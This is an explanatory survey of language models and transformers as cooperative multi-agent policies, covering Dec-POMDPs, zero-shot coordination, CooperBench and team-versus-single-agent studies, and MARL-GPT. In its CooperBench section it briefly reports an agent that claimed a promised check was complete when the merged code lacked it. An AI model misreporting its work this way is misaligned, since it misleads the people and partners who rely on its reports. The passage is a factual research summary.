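# Large language models as cooperative decision-makers: building general policies for teams of agents, and testing how far they coordinate

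## Cooperative decision problems and what a general policy must handle

In cooperative multi-agent decision-making, several agents pursue one goal, each acts on its own observations, and the result depends on how their actions fit together. Examples include robots that share the aisles of a warehouse and software agents that edit the same program. The usual way to build such a team is multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), in which the agents practise together in a simulator and learn from a reward signal. The resulting agents tend to be specialists. Nesterova, Kolosov and colleagues (2026) note in *MARL-GPT* that they typically struggle when the number of agents or the map differs from training.

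Large language models offer another starting point. These neural networks learn to predict the next word across enormous amounts of text, and a trained model can read the rules of an unfamiliar game and start playing at once. The transformer, the network design they are built on, can also learn to predict actions instead of words. Researchers have pursued both ideas in search of a general policy, meaning one decision rule that works for many teams and many tasks. How close they have come depends a good deal on what "general" means, and defining it requires a precise description of the problem.

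### The Dec-POMDP

Two people carrying a sofa down a narrow staircase succeed or fail together, but each has only a partial view. Only the person in front can see the steps, and only the person behind can see a leg of the sofa catching on the banister. The standard model of such a situation is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. The table matches the parts of the definition in Amato (2024), *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, to the staircase example.

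| Part | Symbol | On the staircase |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | I, with n members | The two carriers |
| States | S, with a starting distribution b₀ | Where the sofa is, how it tilts, where the banister juts out |
| Actions | Aᵢ for agent i; a joint action **a** takes one from each agent | Step down, wait, lift, turn |
| Transition function | T(s, **a**, s′) | The chance that the sofa moves from s to s′: if both step it descends, if one steps it may jam |
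| Observations | Oᵢ for agent i, with a probability function O | What each carrier sees and feels after the move |
| Reward | R(s, **a**) | One number for the pair: say +10 for reaching the van, −1 for each scrape |
| Horizon | H | How many steps the job lasts |
| Discount factor | γ, between 0 and 1 | How much a later reward counts against an immediate one |

The task is cooperative because the carriers share a reward. If each carrier had its own reward, the model would be a partially observable stochastic game, of which the Dec-POMDP is the special case with equal rewards. The same model covers communication, since a shout is an action that appears in the other carrier's next observation.

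A policy πᵢ is agent i's rule for choosing an action, given everything that agent has seen and done so far. The history matters because a carrier who felt the sofa jam two steps ago ought to act on it now, and a policy that reacts only to the latest observation can do arbitrarily worse than one with memory. A joint policy π = (π₁, …, πₙ) contains one such rule for each agent. Its expected return is the average total reward the team would collect over many attempts:

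J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Solving a Dec-POMDP means finding the joint policy with the highest expected return. Even toy problems have too many joint policies to search exhaustively. Suppose each carrier has two possible actions and two possible observations per step, and the job lasts five steps. A carrier can then face 31 different histories (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16). A policy must choose an action for each history, so each carrier has 2³¹, or about two billion, possible policies. The pair has 2⁶² joint policies, more than four billion billion.

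Some methods are faster than exhaustive search, but the problem's complexity limits how much faster they can be. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that the finite-horizon problem is complete for nondeterministic exponential time even with only two agents. No polynomial-time algorithm can solve it, and exact solutions most likely take doubly exponential time in the worst case. The problem would be far easier if every agent saw the whole state, because a planner could compute one plan for the team and give each agent its part. In the partially observable case, practical work relies on learning a policy that is good enough.

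### Sequence models as policies

A transformer takes in a sequence of vectors, relates each one to the others, and outputs probabilities over possible continuations. It becomes a policy if the sequence holds an agent's observations and the output ranges over that agent's actions. In MARL-GPT, which Nesterova and colleagues trained on three different games, every number in an observation, such as a teammate's health, becomes one vector. The network adds four more learned vectors to it, which encode the agent that the number describes, that agent's side, the property described and the time step. A bigger team lengthens the sequence, so the same network accepts teams of different sizes up to its maximum input length. A language model can read the observation as a written description, so it needs no such encoding. In one formulation that Amato describes, the prompt is the observation, the complete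 reply is the action, and the dialogue so far serves as the agent's memory. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) distinguish text agents, language models that choose each action in turn, from code agents, which write a program for every role before play begins.

Two kinds of training can produce such a policy. Behaviour cloning is supervised learning from an expert's records. For each recorded observation o and action a, training lowers the loss −log π(a | o), which is large when the policy gives the expert's action a low probability. If the expert turned left in 80 of 100 identical situations, the loss is smallest for a policy that turns left 80 per cent of the time, whether or not left was a good idea, because the loss doesn't take reward into account. In reinforcement learning, the policy acts, the environment returns a reward, and the update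 raises the probability of actions that led to more reward than expected. Because it doesn't copy recorded actions, reinforcement learning can outperform the expert, but it needs a great many trials. The two methods can also be combined. Amato describes a multi-agent decision transformer that first cloned recorded play and then improved through reinforcement learning, with considerably fewer trials than the same reinforcement learning method needed from scratch.

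### The lever game

Most MARL methods train the whole team together, with shared information, and then have each agent act alone. An agent trained this way has played only with teammates from its own training run. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses a very small game to isolate what goes wrong when such an agent plays with a teammate it didn't train with.

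Two players each choose one of ten levers, once, without talking. If they choose different levers, they get nothing. If they choose the same lever, they get 1 for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. There is no hidden state, so partial observability does not contribute to the difficulty.

Self-play means training or testing an agent with copies of itself. Here the copies soon settle on one of the nine levers that pay 1, depending on the random starting point, and score 1 from then on. A second training run also ends with a score of 1, but probably on a different lever. If players from separate runs each choose one of the nine levers, they match with probability 1/9, so their average score is about 0.11.

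Cross-play is the name for this second kind of test, in which an agent meets partners that someone trained or produced independently. Hayler and colleagues score two agents i and j by averaging over both ways of seating them:

J(i, j) = ½ E[J(πᵢ¹, πⱼ²) + J(πⱼ¹, πᵢ²)]

The superscripts mark the role. Which agent takes which role makes no difference in the lever game, but it does in games where the roles differ. A large gap between self-play and cross-play scores, such as 1 against 0.11, is the usual sign that a team's success depends on agreements an outsider does not share.

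The 0.9 lever gives players a way to coordinate. Suppose both players pull it with probability p and otherwise pick evenly among the other nine. Their expected reward is 0.9p² + (1 − p)²/9, which is 0.11 at p = 0, dips to just under 0.10 near p = 0.11, and then rises to 0.9 at p = 1. Pulling the 0.9 lever only occasionally is therefore slightly worse than never pulling it. Players who cannot agree in advance should always pull it, even though its reward is lower. Self-play would never find this strategy, because a player paired with its own copy can always get 1.

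Hu and colleagues' training method, other-play, leads both players to choose the odd lever. In each training episode, every player sees the levers under its own random renumbering, restricted to swaps that leave the game unchanged, so "number four" can refer to a different lever for each player. The method maximises E[J(π¹, φ(π²))], where φ is a random relabelling of this kind. The players can't reliably coordinate on any of the nine equal levers because the numbering differs between them, but the odd lever can't be swapped with any other, so both can find it every time.

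A convention is an arbitrary shared rule that works only if every agent follows it, such as "pull lever four". A stranger cannot guess this rule because the nine levers with equal payoffs are interchangeable, but can work out the case for the 0.9 lever from the payoffs alone. Zero-shot coordination is cooperation with an independently built partner at first meeting, with no prior agreement about the particular game. The developers may agree beforehand on a general method, such as training with other-play, but not on which lever to pull.

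A player is guaranteed 0.9 only if the partner reasons the same way. If the partner is a self-play agent that always pulls lever four, a player who pulls the 0.9 lever gets nothing. The argument also assumes that the levers carry no meaningful labels. Language models read a description of the levers, and a label such as "big red arrow" could lead both players to the same lever, or lead one to choose by label and the other by payoff. Behaviour cloning does not remove the difficulty either. If the records pool equal amounts of play from nine successful pairs, each on its own lever, the best imitation pulls each lever one time in nine, and two copies of the clone match no more often than strangers do.

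### Hanabi and the other test environments

Researchers most often study conventions in Hanabi, a cooperative card game for two to five players. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *The Hanabi Challenge*, proposed it as a benchmark and set out the rules. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and a single 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5. Players see everyone's cards except their own. A hand has five cards in a game for two or three players and four in a larger game. On each turn a player does one of the following:

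- Give a clue: name a colour or a rank and point out every matching card in one teammate's hand. This costs one of the team's eight information tokens.
- Discard a card face up, which recovers a token, and draw a new one. The rules forbid this when the team already has all eight tokens.
- Play a card and draw a new one. If the card comes next in its colour, it joins the stack, and a completed stack returns a token. If it does not fit, it goes to the discard pile and the team loses one of its three lives.

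A game of Hanabi ends when the team completes all five stacks, when it loses its third life, or when the deck runs out and everyone has taken one last turn. Each card in the stacks earns a point, for a maximum of 25. The published rules give a team zero if it loses all its lives, but Bard and colleagues point out that much of the earlier research kept the points earned before the last life was lost. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) calls these strict and partial scoring. A team that loses its last life with 18 cards in its stacks scores 0 under strict scoring and 18 under partial scoring, so readers need to know which rule a study used before they can interpret its Hanabi results.

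A team can give at most 29 clues in a whole game, too few to convey the colour and rank of all 25 cards it needs, so good players also read meaning into the choice of clue. Bard and colleagues give the example of a teammate who holds a playable red 1. Told only that the card is red, the teammate can infer that it is playable, since there would be little reason to mention it otherwise. A stranger could follow that reasoning, but not the convention in *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023), where the clue "blue" means that the partner should play the leftmost card.

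Fukushima and colleagues measured how much players convey through their choice of clue. In 425 online games with human players, the cards played failed 26 percentage points less often than the literal content of the clues and the visible cards would predict. The website's community publishes its own conventions, so the difference would probably be smaller among casual players.

Other environments, most of which Skrynnik, Andreychuk and colleagues (2024), in *POGEMA*, compare, put the strain elsewhere:

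- In Overcooked, two cooks prepare dishes in a small shared kitchen, and the original version lets both see all of it.
- SMACv2, the second StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, gives each unit in a small battle to a separate agent with limited sight, and randomises the make-up of the team and the starting positions.
- Google Research Football is a physics-based 3D football simulator, in which the agents usually play against a scripted opponent.
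- POGEMA places agents on a grid, sometimes more than a thousand of them, where each sees only its surroundings and must reach its own goal without collisions.
- ALEM, from Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, is a survival world, generated anew for each episode, where agents explore, craft, trade, fight and exchange messages.

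Not all of these fit the Dec-POMDP exactly. StarCraft and football have opponents, but when a fixed script controls them, they count as part of the environment and the remaining team is cooperative. POGEMA and ALEM reward agents individually by default. Tessera and colleagues therefore model ALEM as a stochastic game, although their main score measures what the whole team achieves.

Their paper also compares cooperative tasks by the time between two actions that depend on each other. StarCraft units that concentrate fire on one target must act at almost the same moment, while cooks who pass ingredients across a counter can act a few steps apart. In ALEM, one agent may gather wood for a pickaxe that lets a teammate mine stone much later. ALEM also has handovers and tasks that need simultaneous action.

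### Five kinds of generality

The situations in which a policy is used always differ in some way from those it was trained on. The kind of generality a test can show depends on which part of the problem differs from training.

| What is new | What changes in the problem | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Team size | The number of agents, and with it the joint actions and what each agent observes | Three-player Hanabi after training with two players |
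| Map or layout | The starting state; rules and reward stay the same | A kitchen with the pots in other places |
| Partner | Nothing in the problem itself, only the other agents' policies | A lever player from another training run |
| Task in the same game | What earns reward, under the same basic rules | A football drill after training on full matches |
| Game | Everything, including the form of observations and actions | Pathfinding after StarCraft |

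Zero-shot transfer is performing a task absent from training, with no further training. It differs from zero-shot coordination, in which the partner is new but the task may be familiar. SMACv2, for example, randomizes teams and positions, so a policy faces new situations in every battle. But if all the units run policies from one training run, a high score is no evidence that those policies can coordinate with unfamiliar partners.

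Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, found the opposite failure in a small grid game. Two agents start on opposite sides and earn a reward when they stand on different green squares. Agents trained by self-play settled on a convention, such as red going up and blue going down, and failed with partners who had settled on the reverse. Agents trained with a varied population of partners did better with new ones, but they failed when the researchers moved the starting points and the green squares, because they had learned to adapt to other players on only one grid. One kind of generality can still support another. In the same study, agents that practised on many layouts with only their own copies also did well with new partners, which could not have been inferred from their layout scores.

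Changing the team size raises a more basic obstacle. Sudhakar, Nekoei and colleagues (2025), in *A Generalist Hanabi Agent*, observe that the standard Hanabi software encodes the game as a string of bits whose structure changes with the number of players, so a network built for two-player input cannot readily process a three-player game. A text description solves the input problem, because another player only adds a few lines, but the best strategy for three players still differs from the best for two, even under identical rules. Team sizes vary even more in pathfinding. Skrynnik and colleagues consider generalisation to other maps and team sizes essential there, because real systems must handle varying layouts and hundreds or thousands of agents.

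New tasks in a familiar game can require a kind of teamwork that earlier tasks did not. A team that has practised only handovers has had no chance to learn to act simultaneously, even if it knows every rule of the game. Individual skill is not enough either. In ALEM, Tessera and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 did well at the basic survival tasks but much worse at those that required coordination.

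New games are the hardest case to judge. MARL-GPT plays StarCraft, football and pathfinding with a single model, but its training data included expert play from all three, so its results there do not show that it could play a fourth. A language model can at least attempt a fourth from written rules, but it is hard to establish that the game is new to the model, because its training text may have covered the same game or a similar one. Tessera and colleagues addressed this by varying how much they disclosed about ALEM, which builds on an existing game, Craftax. Given the full Craftax rules but none of ALEM's own coordination rules and cues, the open model they tested, Gemma 4 31B, earned almost no coordination reward on the hardest setting.

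## Deciding whether a task needs more than one agent

Warehouse robots work as a team because no robot can be in two aisles at once. Hospitals that are not allowed to pool their patient records have to work as a team to study a rare disease, because each has information the others lack. Both cases require a team because communication between the members is limited, since a central planner that could see everything could act for all of them.

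A group of language models editing one program is usually a chosen team, because one agent could read the whole repository and make every change itself. A developer who splits the work hopes to finish sooner or to keep each agent's attention on a smaller job. But each agent then knows only its own changes, and this kind of partial view is what makes a Dec-POMDP hard. Forced teams can't avoid the risk of deadlock, or of one member never passing on facts the others need. A developer with a chosen team can avoid both problems by going back to one agent, and so needs evidence that the team is worth using.

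### The equal-budget comparison

Evidence that a task needs more than one agent should come from comparing the team with a single agent that has the same total budget of time, money and tokens (the word fragments that models read and write, and that developers pay for). Otherwise, it is unclear whether a better result came from dividing the work or from using more resources. A single agent with twice the tokens could have checked its answer or started again. The result can also depend on which budget is compared, because two agents working in parallel may finish sooner but use more tokens.

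A team of reliable agents can do worse than a single agent if their work doesn't fit together. Suppose two agents each finish their half of a job with probability 0.9, and two finished halves fit together with probability 0.7. The team then succeeds about 57% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.7). A single agent that succeeds 75% of the time would do better, even though it is less reliable on the whole job than either team member is on half of it. To match it, the team's finished halves would have to fit together about 93% of the time (0.75 / 0.81).

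If the single agent also costs half as much as the team, it can make two attempts on the same budget. If the attempts are independent and a reliable test can pick out a good one, its chance of success rises to 1 − 0.25², or about 94%. The team could not reach that even if its two halves always fit together.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a theoretical reason to expect the single agent to do well. Call the correct answer Y, everything the single agent can read C, and the messages that team members pass on M. If the team computes M from C, then

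I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The proof is short. An agent that can see C could write the same messages to itself and then decide exactly as the team would, so the best decision rule based on C can't make more errors than the best one based on M.

This argument doesn't apply to forced teams, where no single agent has C. For chosen teams, it assumes the agent makes full use of what it reads, but real models overlook facts in long or cluttered inputs. A team that filters the material well can then do as well as the single agent. The theorem also compares the best possible decision rules, so its result may not hold for two actual systems with limited computing time.

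Tran and Kiela therefore tested the prediction on questions that require chaining several facts, giving a single agent and each of five team designs the same budget of reasoning tokens. With 500 tokens, averaged over four models and two question sets, the single agent answered 39.0% correctly, compared with 38.0% for agents that debated and 37.6% for agents that worked in sequence. With only 100 tokens, the debating agents scored 37% and the single agent 29%, but that budget leaves almost no room for reasoning. At every larger budget they analysed, the single agent was best or statistically tied for best. With Gemini 2.5, a single call tended to show far less reasoning than the budget allowed, while a team's several calls showed more, and that difference alone could explain some of the apparent gains for teams.

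### CooperBench

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests tasks in which two agents must produce work that fits together, which answering a question doesn't require. The benchmark has 652 tasks from 12 open-source code libraries in four programming languages. In each task, two agents start from the same code and each adds a different feature. The features touch overlapping code but are compatible, which the researchers confirmed by writing a joint solution for every set of features. In 77% of tasks, the reference solutions for the two features conflict when merged directly.

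Each agent works in its own copy of the code, sees only its own feature description and can send its partner free-form messages at any time. A program then merges the two sets of changes, using a small model to resolve trivial differences such as indentation, and runs the tests for both features. The pair succeeds only if the tests for both features pass. In the comparison condition, one agent receives both feature descriptions. Each agent may take up to 100 actions, so the pair is allowed at least as many actions as the single agent.

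GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of tasks as pairs, roughly half their rate alone. The average drop across all five models was smaller, about 30%, partly because two weaker Qwen models solved fewer tasks alone and had less room to fall. The gap was widest on tasks of medium difficulty. The latest version, which Khatua and colleagues presented in October 2026, adds two results that help explain the gap. On tasks where each agent could build its own feature alone, the best models still failed as a pair about half the time, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.5 that the finished halves fit together in the invented example. Pairs of human developers, under the same constraints, solved nine out of ten tasks where agents solved three. The tasks can therefore be split, but the agents were bad at working on the two parts together.

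The October version groups the failures into three kinds:

- **Poor messages.** Agents sent vague, late or inaccurate messages, and some left direct questions unanswered.
- **Broken commitments and wrong expectations.** One agent announced a check at lines 100–104 and later reported it complete, but the merged code did not contain it. Others read a partner's plan and carried on as if the partner's code would not exist.
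- **Trouble with version control.** Agents handled the tools for sharing and merging code badly when they had to coordinate in real time.

Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reproduces an exchange that shows how little a clear warning can achieve. One agent warned its partner that adding both a section header and the first agent's data type would cause a merge conflict. The partner replied that it would add the complete section, including both.

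Messages reduced merge conflicts for most models, and the conflict rate was 29% in runs where an agent opened with a plan, against 51% in the others. But the January version found no significant difference in final success between pairs that could send messages and pairs that could not, even though the agents spent up to a fifth of their actions on messages. Khatua and colleagues attribute this to the agents agreeing on where to edit but neglecting what the code should do. In one case, the agents divided up the line numbers correctly but never discussed the values their functions would use.

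On 46 tasks, success fell from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four. Some decline would be expected if each extra agent adds another feature that has to pass. If every agent had stayed as reliable as the two-agent result implies, success would have been about 57% with three agents and 47% with four. The rest of the drop seems to come from coordination getting harder as agents are added, though 46 tasks from three sets of features is a small sample.

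In later runs with GPT-5.5, a shared code repository raised pairs' scores substantially. On a subset of 50 tasks, CooperBench (2026) recorded 27% for pairs that could not share code and 51% for one agent, a gap as large as GPT-5's. Pairs with a shared repository reached 56%. On nearly the full benchmark, a 23 May report from CooperBench (2026) gave 51% for such pairs, 56% for the single agent and 61% for a more structured team. That team had a lead and a member, with a common task list and a shared folder for notes. The lead combined both sets of changes and reran the tests before submitting.

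That last result puts a team ahead on nearly the full benchmark, but it doesn't show whether the team would still be ahead on an equal budget. The logs held no token counts, but the member typically finished after 2 minutes 12 seconds and the lead after 4 minutes 23, together about 1.7 times the single agent's 3 minutes 50. The single agent might have gained as much from an extra 2 minutes 45 seconds of testing. The team also depended heavily on its tools. On the 50-task subset, success fell from 62% to 33% without the shared folder and to 42% without the task list. With a different agent program around the same model, the team scored 58% and the single agent 56%, and a repeat of the team run scored 50%.

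### Five arrangements on six kinds of work

Coding with deliberate overlaps is a hard case for teams. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, looked at a wider range of work, with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The strongest were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all well behind the leading models of December 2026. Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

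- **Independent:** the agents work alone, and a final step joins their answers without checking them.
- **Centralised:** an orchestrator hands out subtasks, checks the results and combines them.
- **Decentralised:** every agent exchanges arguments with every other until they reach a consensus.
- **Hybrid:** an orchestrator directs the agents, who can also message one another.

Prompts and tools stayed the same across all 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark. The table gives average success rates.

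| Benchmark | Work | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralised) | about 55% (independent) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts across web pages | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralised) | about 21% (independent) |
| Workbench | Office tasks with 16 tools | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralised) | about 56% (independent) |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | 27.8% (centralised) |
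| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported software bugs | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | 44.4% (independent) |
| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | 17.0% (independent) |

The relative changes range from an 81% gain on financial analysis to a 70% loss on crafting, with an average loss of 0.3% over all teams and benchmarks. The small differences in the middle of the table mean little, especially for Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, where each combination had only 20 test items.

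Records of individual runs explain the two extremes. To craft a diorite wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the blocks and crafts the item. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third, although the lookup is instant and every agent can see the inventory. In financial analysis, separate agents could study the regulatory news, a company's filings and the effect on its operations at the same time. Kim and colleagues also scored each benchmark for complexity, and these two had almost the same score (0.41 and 0.42), so complexity alone does not reliably predict whether a team will help.

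The token budgets may not have been equal. Kim and colleagues state that they matched total reasoning tokens, at an average of 4,800 per trial, but centralised teams had nearly the same overall success rate as single agents and less than a third of the successes per token, which implies that the teams used about three times as many tokens. If so, the comparison favoured the teams, and their losses are stronger evidence that single agents did better.

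Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, decentralised ones 7.8 times, hybrid ones 5.1 times and centralised ones 4.4 times. These factors estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause in the record of a run, not the number of wrong answers. Independent teams failed 63% of tasks and single agents 53%, a ratio of about 1.2. The ordering of the four team types is still plausible, because an orchestrator can catch a subagent's mistake before it reaches the final answer, and independent teams have no such check. When the researchers controlled for other features of the teams, however, error amplification did not significantly predict success.

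They also fitted a statistical model to predict which arrangement would suit a task. It identified the best one for 87% of the combinations held back from fitting, against 20% for random choice, but was much weaker at predicting success rates on an unfamiliar kind of task. In the model, using a team hurts performance more when a task involves many tools. That pattern rests on differences between just six benchmarks, and decentralised teams showed a small gain on Workbench, the benchmark with the most tools.

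### What laboratories report

The strongest published cases for teams come from Anthropic, which sells the models. In June 2025, its *How we built our multi-agent research system* described a team in which Claude Opus 4 directed several Claude Sonnet 4 subagents. The team beat a single Claude Opus 4 by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal test of research tasks. One task was to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The lead agent divided the companies among its subagents, while the single agent searched one by one and failed.

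This team is mixed, meaning that its members run on different models, but the mixture is unlikely to explain the gain. On web search, Kim and colleagues found that centralised mixed teams scored on average 12.6 points below teams made up only of the stronger model. The gain more likely comes from using more tokens. In Anthropic's analysis of BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic's research teams used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while single agents used about four times as many, so a team used nearly four times as many as a single agent. Anthropic itself says that teams work mainly because they help to use enough tokens on the problem. This helps when a single agent would run out of context or stop early, and it may well be worth the extra money for an important search, but it isn't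 evidence that a team would do better than a single agent using the same number of tokens.

Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, set 16 agents to work in parallel on a compiler, the program that turns source code into instructions for a processor. Without active human intervention, they wrote 100,000 lines of code over nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of $20,000. The compiler could build the Linux 6.9 operating system kernel for three types of processor. Willison, in *The Claude C Compiler*, relays a review by Chris Lattner, known for the LLVM compiler framework and the Swift language, who judged the result a competent textbook implementation.

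The compiler shows that Claude Opus 4.6 agents could share a large codebase for a long time without wrecking it, though CooperBench scores from a few months earlier gave little reason to expect this. A compiler also has plenty of separate tasks for 16 agents to work on. We don't know what one agent would have built with the same $20,000. It would probably have taken much longer, and for a project of this size the time saved may be reason enough to use a team.

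### Which tasks favour a team

A task is most clearly suited to a team when its parts can be finished without knowledge of one another. CooperBench's *CooperAgents* (June 2026) tested GPT-5.5 on tasks without this property, using the 14 pairs of features with the most code in common. One agent solved five pairs, while a planner that divided the work among parallel agents solved two. In a related trial, 12 of the 14 merges conflicted. Planning could not make these tasks separable because the planner had to divide the work before the code was written, when nobody could know which lines each feature would change.

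Working in turns avoided the conflicts. When the second agent started from the first agent's finished code, the team matched the single agent's score of five pairs. It reached eight when the first agent also left a test that the second agent had to keep passing. On a second set of 14 pairs, where the later agent had not been breaking earlier work, requiring the test lowered the score from nine to eight. These are single runs on few tasks, but they suggest that a simple test where the parts meet helps most when one agent tends to damage another's work. A lead agent that checks the parts can serve the same purpose, and some laboratories now train an orchestrator to do this.

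A team is also more likely to help when a single agent has a low success rate, because there is more room to improve. Kim and colleagues found that extra agents tended to hurt once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This rule held for 94% of 16 further combinations of model and benchmark, but it is best treated as a rough guide. The statistical term behind it was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of effects they had tested, and decentralised teams improved results on Workbench, where a single agent already succeeded 63% of the time. If the rule holds even roughly, a team that was worth using with last year's model may not be with this year's, because the single agent will have improved.

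The last thing to consider is whether time matters more than tokens. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), teams building applications used the fewest tokens per agent at around eight agents, but the total kept rising as teams grew. The customer pays for the total, so a larger team makes sense there only if it delivers sooner or better. On a small job with two separate parts, CooperBench's parallel agents took 4.1 seconds, against 8.0 for agents working in turn, and both features were intact after the merge. Its developers then built a system that starts in parallel, tests whether the changes merge cleanly and switches to working in turn if they don't. It stayed parallel on the separable job but switched on all 20 CooperBench pairs they tried.

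## Training one sequence model on many cooperative tasks

A team of ten agents with five possible actions each has 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, joint actions at every step. The Multi-Agent Transformer, which Wen, Kuba and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning is A Sequence Modeling Problem*, avoids searching through all of them by choosing one agent's action at a time, much as a language model writes a sentence one word at a time. It learned most of its tasks separately. Later networks learn many tasks together, in one case across three different games, so researchers can test how far practice on one cooperative task helps with another.

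### Choosing actions one after another

An action's advantage is the extra reward the team can expect from it, compared with carrying on under the current policy. Let Q(o, **a**) be the expected return when the agents observe o and take the joint action **a**, and let V(o) be the expected return before anyone has chosen. The joint advantage is Q(o, **a**) − V(o). The advantage decomposition theorem, which Wen and colleagues took from earlier work, splits it into one term per agent:

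A(o, **a**) = A₁(o, a₁) + A₂(o, a₁, a₂) + … + Aₙ(o, a₁, …, aₙ)

Each term is the change in expected return when one more agent chooses an action, given the actions of the agents before it. The equation holds because the intermediate expected returns cancel when the terms are added, leaving only Q(o, **a**) − V(o). It holds for any order of the agents.

Suppose two agents each pick A or B. Matching on A gives a reward of 10, matching on B gives 8, and a mismatch gives 0. If both pick at random, the expected reward is 4.5. If the first agent commits to A while the second still picks at random, the expected reward rises to 5. If the second agent then also picks A, the reward rises to 10.

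| First agent | Its advantage | Second agent | Its advantage | Joint advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | A | 5 | 5.5 |
| A | 0.5 | B | −5 | −4.5 |
| B | −0.5 | B | 4 | 3.5 |
| B | −0.5 | A | −4 | −4.5 |

If each agent in turn picks an action with a positive advantage, the joint advantage is also positive. Ten agents with five actions each therefore need to compare only 50 options (10 × 5) instead of nearly ten million joint actions (5¹⁰).

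Knowing the earlier choices helps most when the agents have to do different things. For example, two robots at a junction might earn 1 if exactly one of them goes. If each currently goes with probability 0.4, the expected reward for either robot is 0.6 if it goes and 0.4 if it waits. If both therefore decide to go, they collide. But if the second robot sees that the first is going, it waits, and the team earns 1.

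The theorem guarantees an improvement, but not the best outcome. In the A-or-B game, suppose both agents currently pick B 80% of the time. The first agent's advantage is then 0.88 for B and −3.52 for A, so it picks B, the second agent follows, and the team earns 8 instead of 10. The team stays there because neither agent can gain by switching alone, a situation known as a Nash equilibrium. The theory behind the Multi-Agent Transformer guarantees only that training ends at a Nash equilibrium.

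The network consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder reads the observations of all the agents, relates them to one another and learns to predict the expected return. The decoder outputs probabilities for the first agent's action, then takes the chosen action as input for the second agent, and so on. A mask prevents each agent's output from depending on the actions of later agents. Training can handle all the agents in parallel because their actions are already recorded, but when the agents act, the decoder has to produce their actions one at a time. The network is trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method that limits how far one update can shift the policy.

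The drawback is that later agents must see what earlier agents have chosen, and every choice draws on everyone's observations. The team therefore needs a central controller, or a fast and reliable link between the agents at every step, whereas a joint policy in the Dec-POMDP sense has each agent act on its own history. Wen and colleagues tested a variant without the decoder, in which each agent acts separately. In the first StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, this variant won 83% of battles with five marines against six, compared with 91% for the full network. With 25 marines a side, it won 87%, compared with 100%. On several other battles, both versions won every time.

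Wen and colleagues also trained one network on eight StarCraft battles and tested it on six others. Without further training, it won every game with eight marines a side, a battle that closely resembles some it had trained on, but only 0% to 3% of games in the other five. After further training with 10% of the usual number of examples, it won 71% of games with 27 marines against 30, while the same network without the earlier training won 0.3%.

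### MARL-GPT

Transformers had already begun to learn many single-agent tasks. DeepMind's Gato (2022) used one network to play Atari games, caption images and control a robot arm. The Multi-Game Decision Transformer, also from 2022, learned dozens of Atari games from recorded play.

Doing the same for teams requires recordings of skilled teams, and few large collections exist. Nesterova and colleagues produced their own for MARL-GPT, which appeared in April 2026.

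| Game | Experts | Recorded examples |
|---|---|---|
| SMACv2 (StarCraft) | Agents that learned by PPO from a billion observations | 400 million |
| Google Research Football | A separate PPO expert for each drill, and for full matches against each of three opponents | 100 million |
| POGEMA (pathfinding) | RHCR, a planner that sees the whole map and plans for all agents | About 1.1 billion |

Each example contains one agent's observation, the expert's action, the actions the rules allowed at that moment, and the reward. The experts needed a lot of training, including 20 billion steps for each of the three that played full football matches.

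The four learned vectors that MARL-GPT adds to each number let it read all three games in one format. Suppose a StarCraft unit noticed one step ago that its second ally had 60% of its health left. If L is the layer, shared by all games, that turns a number into a vector, the input for this observation is

token = L(0.6) + e_index(2) + e_team(ally) + e_property(health) + e_time(1)

The added vectors make it much easier for the network to distinguish a health of 0.6 from a horizontal position of 0.6. In StarCraft and football, the input covers the last six steps, which gives the network some memory. Unlike the Multi-Agent Transformer, MARL-GPT runs separately for each agent, using only that agent's observations.

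The network has two outputs. The actor gives a probability for each action. The critic estimates the return that would follow each action, and training adjusts it in two ways. It moves the estimate for a recorded action towards the target

y = r + γQ̄(o′, a′)

which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next step, as judged by a slower-changing copy of the network. Training also pushes down the estimates for actions the actor considers unlikely. The recordings contain few examples of those actions, so nothing else would correct an estimate that was too high. The critic sorts returns into 20 bins and predicts the right bin, because large networks tend to learn this more reliably than an exact number.

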